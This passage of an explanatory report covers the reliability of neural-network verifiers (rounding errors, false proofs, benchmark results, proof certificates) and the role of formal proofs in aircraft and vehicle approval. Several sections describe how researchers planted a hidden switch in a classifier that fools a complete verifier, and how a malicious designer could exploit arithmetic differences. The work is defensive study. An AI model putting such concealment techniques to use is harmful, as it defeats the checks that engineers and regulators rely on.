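A verifier's answer can be wrong even if the engineer has written the property correctly. Most verifiers model the network with real numbers but compute with rounded ones, and their code can contain bugs. The software in the vehicle may also compute something slightly different from the network that the verifier analysed. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the reported input through the network, but a false report that the property holds is more dangerous because it usually comes with nothing an engineer can test.

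### How rounding can switch a ReLU

Computers usually store real numbers in *floating-point* form, with an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for running networks, has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million, but only the even ones from there to about 33.6 million. The processor rounds any odd result in that upper range.

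Suppose that a neuron adds the four terms 20,000,000, 1, −20,000,000 and −0.5. The exact sum is 0.5, but the computed sum depends on the order:

| Order of addition | After two terms | After three terms | Result | ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000,000 + 1 − 20,000,000 − 0.5 | 20,000,000 | 0 | −0.5 | Off |
| 20,000,000 − 20,000,000 + 1 − 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | On |

Both orders are valid. A graphics processor may add terms in parallel groups, and an optimisation solver may rearrange the equations before solving them.

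The effect is much smaller with weights of ordinary size. Rounding might change a sum from 0.0000001 to −0.0000001, which also switches the ReLU off, but the neuron's output then changes by only 0.0000001. Rounding is therefore a risk to a proof mainly when the property holds by a tiny margin or the network multiplies small errors by large weights.

### False proofs from complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, to search for tiny margins in two ordinary image classifiers. They took an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used MIPVerify to find the permitted input that came closest to a different answer, and randomly changed its pixels by about 0.0000002 at a time until the network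 gave that answer when run.

The experiment tested 32 images from each of two datasets with each of five versions of the code that computes the convolution layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an input that contradicted MIPVerify's proof. This happened with all five versions, but most often with the one that used the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, where it happened in 32 of 64 cases.

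Jia and Rinard had adjusted each image until almost no margin remained, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of all robustness proofs are false. The relaxation-based method CROWN, whose loose bounds left some room for rounding errors, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN's proof was false in all five versions of the code, so loose bounds don't guarantee that a proof is correct.

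Large weights can cause much larger errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network with a neuron whose highest value is ω + 1 − ω, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver that adds the 1 earlier loses it to rounding, even in double precision (53 binary digits), and treats the neuron as always off. Across 8,500 combinations of ω and another parameter, MIPVerify missed the counterexample every time with each of three solvers.

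Anyone inspecting the network would notice a weight of ω = 2⁵⁴, about 18 quadrillion, so Zombori and colleagues replaced it with a product of smaller weights spread over extra layers. These weights average about 6.5 with 20 extra layers and 2.1 with 50. All three solvers still gave wrong answers on more than 92% of the disguised networks, and on all of them when ω was larger.

They then used the neuron as a hidden switch in a handwritten-digit classifier. Whenever the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. Since MIPVerify allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, it should have found a violation for every test image, but it reported violations for 4.38% of them, the same as for the network without the switch.

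Their defence is to change each weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which leaves the accuracy the same. The two large weights then no longer cancel exactly. In about half the cases the neuron stays off, which disables the switch. Otherwise the neuron turns on even without rounding errors, so the verifier can detect the switch. In one such network, MIPVerify found violations for 98.3% of the test images. The defence only helps if the engineer installs the altered network. Zombori and colleagues also expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

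A team that trained its own network has little reason to fear a planted switch. The risk is greater for someone who gets the weights from a supplier and relies on the verifier to find problems.

### The verified network and the installed one

Better arithmetic in the verifier would not remove every discrepancy. The first hidden neuron of network E has a weight of 4/3, which no binary floating-point format can store exactly. The nearest single-precision number is about 0.00000004 larger. At the input (3/4, 1), E has z₁ = 0 and an output of exactly 3/4. With the stored weight, z₁ is 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, and the output exceeds 3/4 by the same amount. The stored network therefore violates the property "the output is at most 3/4", even though E satisfies it.

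The computed value of z₁ for this input depends on the processor. If the processor rounds the product of the weight and 3/4 before subtracting x₂, it gets z₁ = 0. Many processors can instead multiply and add in one step with a single rounding, which gives the positive value.

An error of this size wouldn't matter to an aircraft, but other differences can be larger. Some hardware runs networks in bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a distance of around 50,000 feet by up to 128 feet. Jia and Rinard point out that such a change can invalidate a proof made for another format. A converter may also omit the input scaling or apply it twice. Since ONNX has no formal definition, two programs can interpret the same file differently.

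A malicious designer could exploit these differences even if the verifier handles real numbers correctly. The verifier will calculate that the four-term neuron outputs 0.5, which is true of the mathematical network, but a computer that adds the terms in the first order gets 0. The designer could plant this neuron as a switch that makes the network safe in exact arithmetic and unsafe on the target computer.

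Bak and Tran avoid this problem for the network's part of their ACAS Xu analysis by running the network on every rounded input. If they used the aircraft's code and processor, they would get the advisories it actually gives.

### Bugs in verifiers

In the 2023 verifier competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

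Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs, the planted counterexamples, and correct answers almost everywhere else. They discarded every planted counterexample that they could find with strong search methods, including projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The remaining 206 are hard to find because they lie very close to the border between two answers. Any verifier that reports a proof for a query with one of these counterexamples is wrong.

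| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 10 with neuron splits, 7 with input splits | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 with neuron splits, 4 with input splits | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with hyperbolic tangents, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use the software library auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when this wasn't so. Its developers have since fixed the error. Until then, an engineer who checked one verifier's result with the other would have received the same wrong answer twice. For Marabou's false proofs,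 the developers suspect a problem in its interaction with the solver Gurobi, but they haven't found the exact cause.

None of the verifiers gave a false proof for networks that consist only of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs. This is encouraging for the ACAS Xu networks, which are of this type. However, many queries timed out after 100 seconds, which left fewer chances for a false proof. PyRAT's lack of false proofs is therefore weaker evidence that it is reliable, because it proved fewer of the queries without planted counterexamples than most of the other verifiers.

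The competition has adopted the idea. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every query in that year's SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so developers knew the right answer in advance. In the 2026 version, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 queries, so developers can no longer assume that every property is false.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

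Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues recorded as incorrect in the main track:

| Tool | Recorded errors | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 | 17 different ones |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Text classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Text classifiers (54), ACAS Xu (1), others (3) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from 3SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | Distorted digit images (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
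| SobolBox | 2 | One other benchmark |
| CORA | 1 | Networks built from 3SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers overstate how often verifiers claim to prove false properties, because they also count violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, received no credit for any counterexample. On several benchmarks it had exactly as many errors as there were false properties, so it probably detected many of the violations but failed to supply a valid counterexample.

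In the ACAS Xu results, ACT received credit for 46 of the 47 false properties, so at least two of its three errors were on true properties, for which it must have reported violations that don't exist. The verifier nnenum proved all 139 true properties, so its one error was on a false property. It either claimed to have proved that property or gave an invalid counterexample.

The 3SAT networks are unusually sensitive to rounding because a counterexample has to make one of the outputs exactly 0, and even a tiny positive value would exclude it. This might explain the errors by SuperSimple and CORA, though Ladner and colleagues don't give the causes.

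Five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. But the competition usually detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark from 2023, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN had the second most, with 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but Marabou's unsound result in 2023 also seemed correct at the time.

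### Replaying counterexamples

Replaying a counterexample, by running the reported input through the network again, takes a fraction of a second. The 2026 competition required the input to meet the input constraints exactly and evaluated it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. If the outputs violated the property only when the organisers allowed an error of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Earlier competitions applied a tolerance to the input constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct.

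For an aircraft, the replay should run the installed code on the same type of processor the aircraft uses. If the violation disappears, the property is still undecided, because a slightly different input might violate it on the same hardware.

### Allowing for rounding errors

A verifier can keep its bounds valid by *outward rounding*, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the first order of addition above, the bounds on 20,000,000 + 1 are 20,000,000 and 20,000,002. After the two subtractions, they are −0.5 and 1.5. Within these bounds the ReLU could be on or off, so the verifier has to consider both cases, but it won't report a false result for either.

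This interval is guaranteed to contain the exact result, but it doesn't always cover every order in which the deployed program might add the terms. To cover every order, the verifier can widen the interval by a standard bound on the rounding error of a sum. For n terms in single precision, this bound is about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the four terms, it is about 7.2, which gives an interval between −6.7 and 7.7, though the margin is tiny with ordinary weights.

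An engineer can also handle the deployed network's errors separately. If its output never differs from the exact output by more than δ, a proof that the exact output is at most c − δ guarantees that the deployed output is at most c. Guessing a small δ isn't enough. Jia and Rinard reject the similar idea of verifying robustness for pixel changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because the verifier's own error may exceed the difference.

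*Exact rational arithmetic* removes rounding from the verifier, since every floating-point weight can be written exactly as a fraction. The fractions get longer with each operation, and Jia and Rinard doubt that exact solvers would be fast enough for large networks. The verifier would also have to compute its neuron bounds exactly. Approximating the weights by simpler fractions, as in Preto and Finger's logical formulas, introduces an error that must be bounded separately. An exact proof still applies only to a network run in exact arithmetic, which the common software libraries don't provide.

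The alternative is to change the network. A *quantised* network restricts weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps, so a computer can run it with whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers are the same in every order, provided they don't become too large for the processor's number format. The verifier and the aircraft can then perform exactly the same calculation. Quantising makes the network coarser, and the designer has to train and verify it in its quantised form.

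### Certificates for a proof

Outward rounding doesn't protect against programming errors. To catch these, the verifier can output a *certificate*, a proof that a smaller and simpler program can check. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, the certificate is a nonnegative multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that adding the multiplied inequalities gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 1. *Farkas' lemma* guarantees that these multipliers exist.

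The function g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1/2) from the section on case splits shows how this works. To prove that g is always below 0.6, the verifier assumes the violation h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.6 and splits on the state of the first neuron. Two inequalities are enough in each case:

| Case | From the second ReLU | Violation | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x ≤ 0, so h₁ = 0 | h₂ ≥ 0 | −h₂ ≥ 0.6 | 0 ≥ 0.6 |
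| x ≥ 0, so h₁ = x | h₂ − x ≥ −1/2 | x − h₂ ≥ 0.6 | 0 ≥ 0.1 |

All the multipliers here are 1. If the solver had stored the second ReLU's inequality in the last row as 2h₂ − 2x ≥ −1, its multiplier would be 1/2.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each inequality comes from the query or from the case in question, and that the summed inequalities are impossible. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, and the checker can do the additions with exact fractions.

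For a larger network, the certificate is a tree. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes the version Marabou produces. Each branching point is a case split on one ReLU, and each leaf contains the multipliers that rule out its case. The tree also contains *lemmas*, which are tighter bounds that the solver derived, with their own multipliers. The earlier proof for network E contains such a lemma. The multipliers 4/3 and 1/3 show that z₁ is at most 0, and the ReLU rule then gives h₁ = 0. With a similar bound on the second neuron, the proof needs no case split, so the tree has only one node.

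### What certificates cost and what they leave out

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added these certificates to Marabou. The solver must record multipliers for every lemma and leaf as it searches, and checking them takes additional time. In the experiments, checking failed at 77 leaves because the recorded multipliers did not give a contradiction, probably due to rounding. If even one leaf fails, part of the input set remains unproved. The certificate also doesn't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before recording begins, so the checker can't detect an error there.

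A later version of Marabou, described in *PICID* (2025), tests each set of multipliers before writing it to the proof. If the test fails, it marks the case for a slower, numerically stable solver, which either repairs the proof or exposes a mistake. This version writes its proofs in Alethe, a format for SMT solvers, so the checker doesn't have to come from Marabou's developers.

Storing proofs can become a problem. A proof's size depends heavily on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Reluplex made 548,000 splits to prove ACAS Xu property 6. If each leaf of a proof tree that size stored an eight-byte multiplier for each of the network's 305 weighted sums, the proof would take up about 1.3 GB, excluding lemmas. Modern verifiers need fewer splits for many queries,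 which would also shorten the proofs.

The checker is also a program, so it can have bugs. Marabou's original checker was ordinary software, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) mentions that a precise, formally verified one was under development. The Imandra project built such a checker in a theorem prover, where developers can prove that it accepts only valid certificates. An engineer then has to trust the theorem prover and a short description of the query, but not Marabou's much larger code.

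Most verifiers can't yet produce certificates that an independent program can check. Even Marabou produces them only for some of the network types and options it supports. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, so its 2026 rankings rely on "proved" answers that no independent program has checked. In principle, verifiers based on linear bounds could produce similar certificates, because their tuned lines also amount to multipliers for linear inequalities.

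A valid certificate proves only that the constraints in the query have no solution. The constraints may not match the installed network, or the engineer may have chosen the wrong property.

### What to ask for before accepting a result

1. The exact network and property files, the verifier's version and settings, and a statement of whether the result applies to real-number or floating-point arithmetic.
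2. For a violation, an input that meets the constraints exactly and still violates the property when the installed code runs it.
3. For a proof, a certificate that an independent checker has accepted in full, with no failed leaves. If the verifier can't produce one, a second verifier should confirm the result without using the same bounding library or solver.
4. A margin in the proved property that is larger than a calculated limit on the installed network's rounding error.
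5. The verifier's results on networks with hidden counterexamples and the same types of layers.
6. A new check after any change to the weights, number format, compiler or processor.

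## What a proof contributes to approval of aircraft and road vehicles

An aviation authority approves a product after evaluating an argument that it meets the regulations. Applicants usually make that argument by following recognised standards, but Pagetti (2022) points out in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* that existing standards do not address machine learning. A formal proof can supply some of the missing evidence, but how much depends mainly on whether anyone can write down what the network is supposed to do.

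### Why conventional software evidence fits networks badly

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts software into design assurance levels (DALs), from level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Two of the standard's methods help developers find unintended functions. *Traceability* links each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement, so developers can spot code that no requirement calls for. *Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have run. If the tests for all requirements don't run some of the code, a requirement or a test is missing, or the code should not be there.

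Neither method reveals much about a network. ACAS Xu property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead and closing, is a requirement on a whole network, and none of the network's roughly 13,000 weights and biases implements it alone. The code is a short loop of multiplications, additions and ReLUs that would be the same for any other weights. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), who works for the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, therefore calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for networks.

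Full coverage is too easy to reach. Suppose a program for network E evaluates both hidden neurons with the same statement, "if z is positive, output z, otherwise output 0". The input (1/8, 1/2) turns the first neuron off and the second on, so this one test runs both branches. It would also run both in a badly trained network with the same on-off pattern. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer likewise note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

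DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs as certification evidence. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) emphasises that the methods must be sound. With DO-333, an engineer could prove that the code evaluates the given weights correctly, but this would not show that the weights are the right ones.

### What a proof can be evidence for

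The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Its concept paper adds objectives for data, training and the trained model to the usual development process. The second issue appeared on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Cofer divides the search for unintended behaviour into three parts: *generalisation* for inputs between the training points, *stability* for small changes around those points, and *robustness* for inputs near the edge of the permitted operating conditions. "Local robustness" in the verification literature is therefore closer to what Cofer calls stability.

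Formal proof is useful for some of the questions an authority will ask and useless for others:

| Question | Possible contribution of a proof |
| --- | --- |
| Can a small input change cause a large output change? | A direct answer for each set of inputs checked |
| Does the network behave properly near its operating limits? | A direct answer, if the limits are constraints on the inputs |
| How large can the error be between training points? | An upper limit, if there is a reference function to compare with |
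| Does the network behave as intended? | A direct answer for each behaviour that someone has stated formally |
| Does the installed network match the trained one? | A limit on the difference between their outputs |
| Are the training data accurate and representative? | None |
| Are the requirements correct and complete? | None, although a counterexample can expose a bad requirement |
| Do the sensors and perception software deliver correct inputs? | None, because the proof assumes that they do |

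The third question is difficult for most networks because there is no reference function, but it is easier when the network replaces an existing algorithm. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace describes a method for such networks with few inputs. The engineer divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. This method guarantees the error limit, whereas statistical methods give one only with some level of confidence.

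EASA and Collins tested formal methods against the learning-assurance objectives in a joint project called ForMuLA, which published its report in April 2023. Their example was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. EASA reports that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. Cofer's outline of the project also lists monotonicity, the requirement that an output only rise, or only fall, as some input increases. The project used statistical methods to check the quality of the data.

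The example was a cautious choice because maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The report recommends no particular tool, and EASA says that formal methods need further development to handle larger models. Three convolutional networks for the same task are now a benchmark in the annual verifier competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, Collins proposed the benchmark to give verification researchers a realistic case from future avionics.

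Cofer also gives an example closer to collision avoidance, in which he and two colleagues used Marabou to check a Boeing network. They confirmed that the ownship always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But they found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, a fault that traceability and coverage would not have revealed.

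### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). These specifications are generic, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation.

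Under the concept paper, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline with supervised learning, and none at assurance levels A or B. This excludes, for now, any network whose wrong advice could cause a catastrophe, whatever its designers can prove about it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods, run-time monitors and automatically generated test data among the techniques being explored as acceptable means of compliance.

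The FAA starts from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours static networks, which no longer learn in operation, and begins with less critical functions. If existing methods do not fit an application, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance for that case in an issue paper.

Collins has obtained such an agreement for a network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the function is only level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results as verification evidence.

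The FAA has also sponsored research on a more demanding case, an AI-assisted system for aligning an aircraft with the runway. Paul, Prince and colleagues use this system to develop an approach based on three "overarching properties". *Intent* means that the defined behaviour is what the users need, *correctness* means that the product implements that behaviour, and *innocuity* means that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. A formal proof mainly supports correctness. It can support innocuity if someone can define the harm, but it does little to establish intent.

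Both authorities expect to draw on an industry standard that does not yet seem to be final. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), describes what a standard for machine learning would need. The standard is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced.

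The standard's publication date has been uncertain. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, while EUROCAE had listed 31 December 2026 on its website. The abstract of a keynote at the 2026 DATE conference, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, describes the standard as still in development and predicts a large role for formal methods. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, still called the standard "forthcoming" and used its earlier number, AS6983.

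### A hybrid of networks and tables

Collision avoidance has an advantage over most tasks for neural networks, because the lookup table already gives the right answer for every state on its grid. Pagetti calls it the "simplest situation" for this reason. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treat the table as the requirement. Their design uses the networks only where they provably agree with it:

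1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners. Then try to prove that the network gives no other advisory anywhere in the box.
3. If the proof fails, store the box and the corresponding part of the table. The stored parts form the *safety net*.
4. In flight, find the box that contains the current state. Use the table if the box is in the safety net, and the network otherwise.

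A timeout or a loose bound does not reduce safety here, because the system still uses the table for any box without a proof. The verifier must be sound, but its failures to find a proof only increase memory use. The design also avoids arguments about whether the engineer has chosen enough properties, since it compares the network with the table everywhere.

The comparison is strict in 87% of the boxes, where the table has the same advisory at every corner. In the others, it allows the network to give any of the corner advisories. If the corners include both "strong left" and "strong right", the network may give either, and may even switch between them inside the box.

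Damour and colleagues tested the design for aircraft without vertical separation, with the ownship at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414, which gives 304,000 boxes. For each type of network, the fast bounding tool DeepPoly ran for about a quarter of an hour, and the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then needed between 48 and 63 hours for the boxes it had left undecided. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case because the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. They did not prove this, and many of the near collisions that Bak and Tran found in the original networks involved a slow ownship.

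Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, gives later results, including some with variable speeds, which require about 36.8 million boxes:

| Networks | Boxes proved, fixed speeds | Time | Boxes proved, variable speeds | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ACAS Xu networks | 84% | 5 days | – | Over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | – | Over a month |
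| "deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The labels in quotation marks are Pagetti's. The last one probably refers to networks whose Lipschitz constant the designers limited during training. These networks were far quicker to check than the others, but they need a slightly larger safety net than the "adversarial" networks. The percentages are proportions of boxes, so they do not measure how often an aircraft would use the table in flight. That frequency could be higher than 7%, because the hardest boxes to prove are those in which the system orders a turn.

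The memory savings are large, but published figures conflict. The full table takes 4 GB, and Pagetti gives 3 MB for the networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* attributes 122 MB and 218 MB of network parameters to the two best designs of Damour and colleagues, with safety nets of 162 kB and 39 kB. Damour and colleagues themselves report only about 4 kB of failed boxes for the same two designs. Pagetti's 3 MB is the more plausible figure for the networks, since the 45 original ACAS Xu networks occupy less than 3 MB. Even at 218 MB, the networks would be 18 times smaller than the table.

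With variable speeds, the safety net becomes the larger part. About 2.4 million boxes remain unproved in the best case. Damour and colleagues store the lower and upper limit of every input, which takes 40 bytes for a box with five inputs, so the list of boxes alone would occupy about 97 MB. Marking the unproved boxes with one bit for each of the 36.8 million boxes would take 4.6 MB, though their table entries would still add to this. The saving therefore depends as much on how the designer stores the unproved boxes as on how well the network compresses the rest.

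The German Aerospace Center's paper describes a simpler approach for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, which is to run each network at every grid point of the table and store the points where its answer is wrong. In the best designs, the networks represent at least 97% of the data correctly. Together, the network and its stored points are almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS. This approach needs no verifier, but the guarantee covers only the grid points, so it would apply in flight only if the software first rounded each measurement to the grid, as in Bak and Tran's analysis.

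A network that matches its table perfectly can still give unsafe advice, because it reproduces any faults in the table. Researchers who compared an ACAS X table with regions they had proved safe found situations in which following the table could lead to a near collision. Damour and colleagues accept the table because it belongs to a standard that the authorities already recognise, so the proof only has to show that the network replacing it is no worse.

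The whole argument takes the form of an *assurance case*, a structure that links each claim to its evidence. This one has 120 elements. The box-by-box proof supports the claim that the designers have found and mitigated every situation in which the network disagrees with the table. Other parts cover the system requirements and the simulations that compare the hybrid with the original tables. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) relate the argument to the draft SAE–EUROCAE standard, but warn that the final version of the standard may require changes.

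### Road vehicles

None of the main standards for automated driving requires a formal proof about a neural network. ISO 26262, the general standard for vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest safety levels. However, it was written for conventional code and lets manufacturers use other methods.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Manufacturers who follow it reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A proof can cover a known scenario if an engineer can express the scenario as constraints on the network's inputs. A verifier can also find an unknown hazard, but only within the input set the engineer specified. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety process to AI components,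 including their data, their requirements and an assurance argument. Formal verification can contribute to this argument but is not required for it.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and in-service monitoring.

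Some of the lane-keeping requirements are precise enough to verify formally. In its original version, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in if, among other conditions, the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 · 6) + 0.35

seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Multiplying by v gives a minimum gap of v²/12 + 0.35v. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car has to cope with any gap above 11.8 metres. This is the same type of formula as the braking envelope that Teuber and colleagues used, with a deceleration of 6 and a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. A manufacturer could therefore prove that a braking controller meets the requirement, given the correct gap and speed.

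### The dispute over what a proof is worth

A formal proof covers every input in a specified set, however rare. This is useful because testing alone would take too long to demonstrate the low failure rates expected in aviation. Authorities usually expect the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. If a system runs for N independent hours without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/N per hour, so demonstrating one in a billion would take about three billion hours without a failure. Simulation can produce hours faster than flight, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated encounters are.

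Sceptics reply that researchers have mostly proved the wrong properties. Damour and colleagues note that Katz and colleagues' ten ACAS Xu properties have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard, and doubt that such properties would be enough for certification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* adds that exact verification requires exponential computation, and cites a systematic review of certification research which concluded that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. The closed-loop studies support the complaint about the choice of properties, since the ACAS Xu networks satisfy many of the ten and still allow near collisions.

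This is a strong objection to narrow properties, but it does not apply to the hybrid design, where the proof covers agreement with a complete specification. Complete specifications are rare, however. Cofer makes a related observation about aviation in general. When engineers use a simple network to save memory or computing time, they may be able to show that it has no unintended functions, but they also have alternatives to machine learning. The case for formal proof is therefore strongest for the networks that are needed least, because perception, where networks are most useful, is the hardest task to verify.

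Even for simple networks, proof is only one kind of evidence that could support approval. Cofer suggests that a level D network could be approved as a "black box" that engineers test against its requirements. He thinks networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be approved up to level A, with formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data as evidence that they have no unintended behaviour. He expects that complex networks will not yet be able to meet the objectives.

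A run-time monitor, like the shields described earlier, can replace much of the evidence about the network, but the monitor itself must be verified. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and switches to a backup planner if the network's plan looks unsafe. The test cases included a deliberately defective network. Monitors for camera networks are a weaker substitute. Pagetti reports that a monitor designed to recognise unfamiliar images may reject the network's correct answers, and that the monitor that best recognises such images isn't always the best at detecting the network's errors.

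An applicant seeking approval for a critical function will probably need simulation, monitoring and proof. The proof deserves the most weight when the specification is complete and the network has few inputs, as in the hybrid design, and much less when the engineer has chosen only a handful of properties to prove and many other failures are possible.

There is no well-known example of a certified aircraft system or road vehicle whose approval was based on a formal proof about a neural network. Manufacturers rarely publish their certification evidence, so an unpublicised case could exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine-learning applications by the end of 2025, but they do not link these to formal proofs. The FAA's agreement with Collins on the cruising-altitude network is a firmer precedent, but it establishes what evidence the FAA will accept for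 a low-risk function, and Collins offered test results as its verification evidence.
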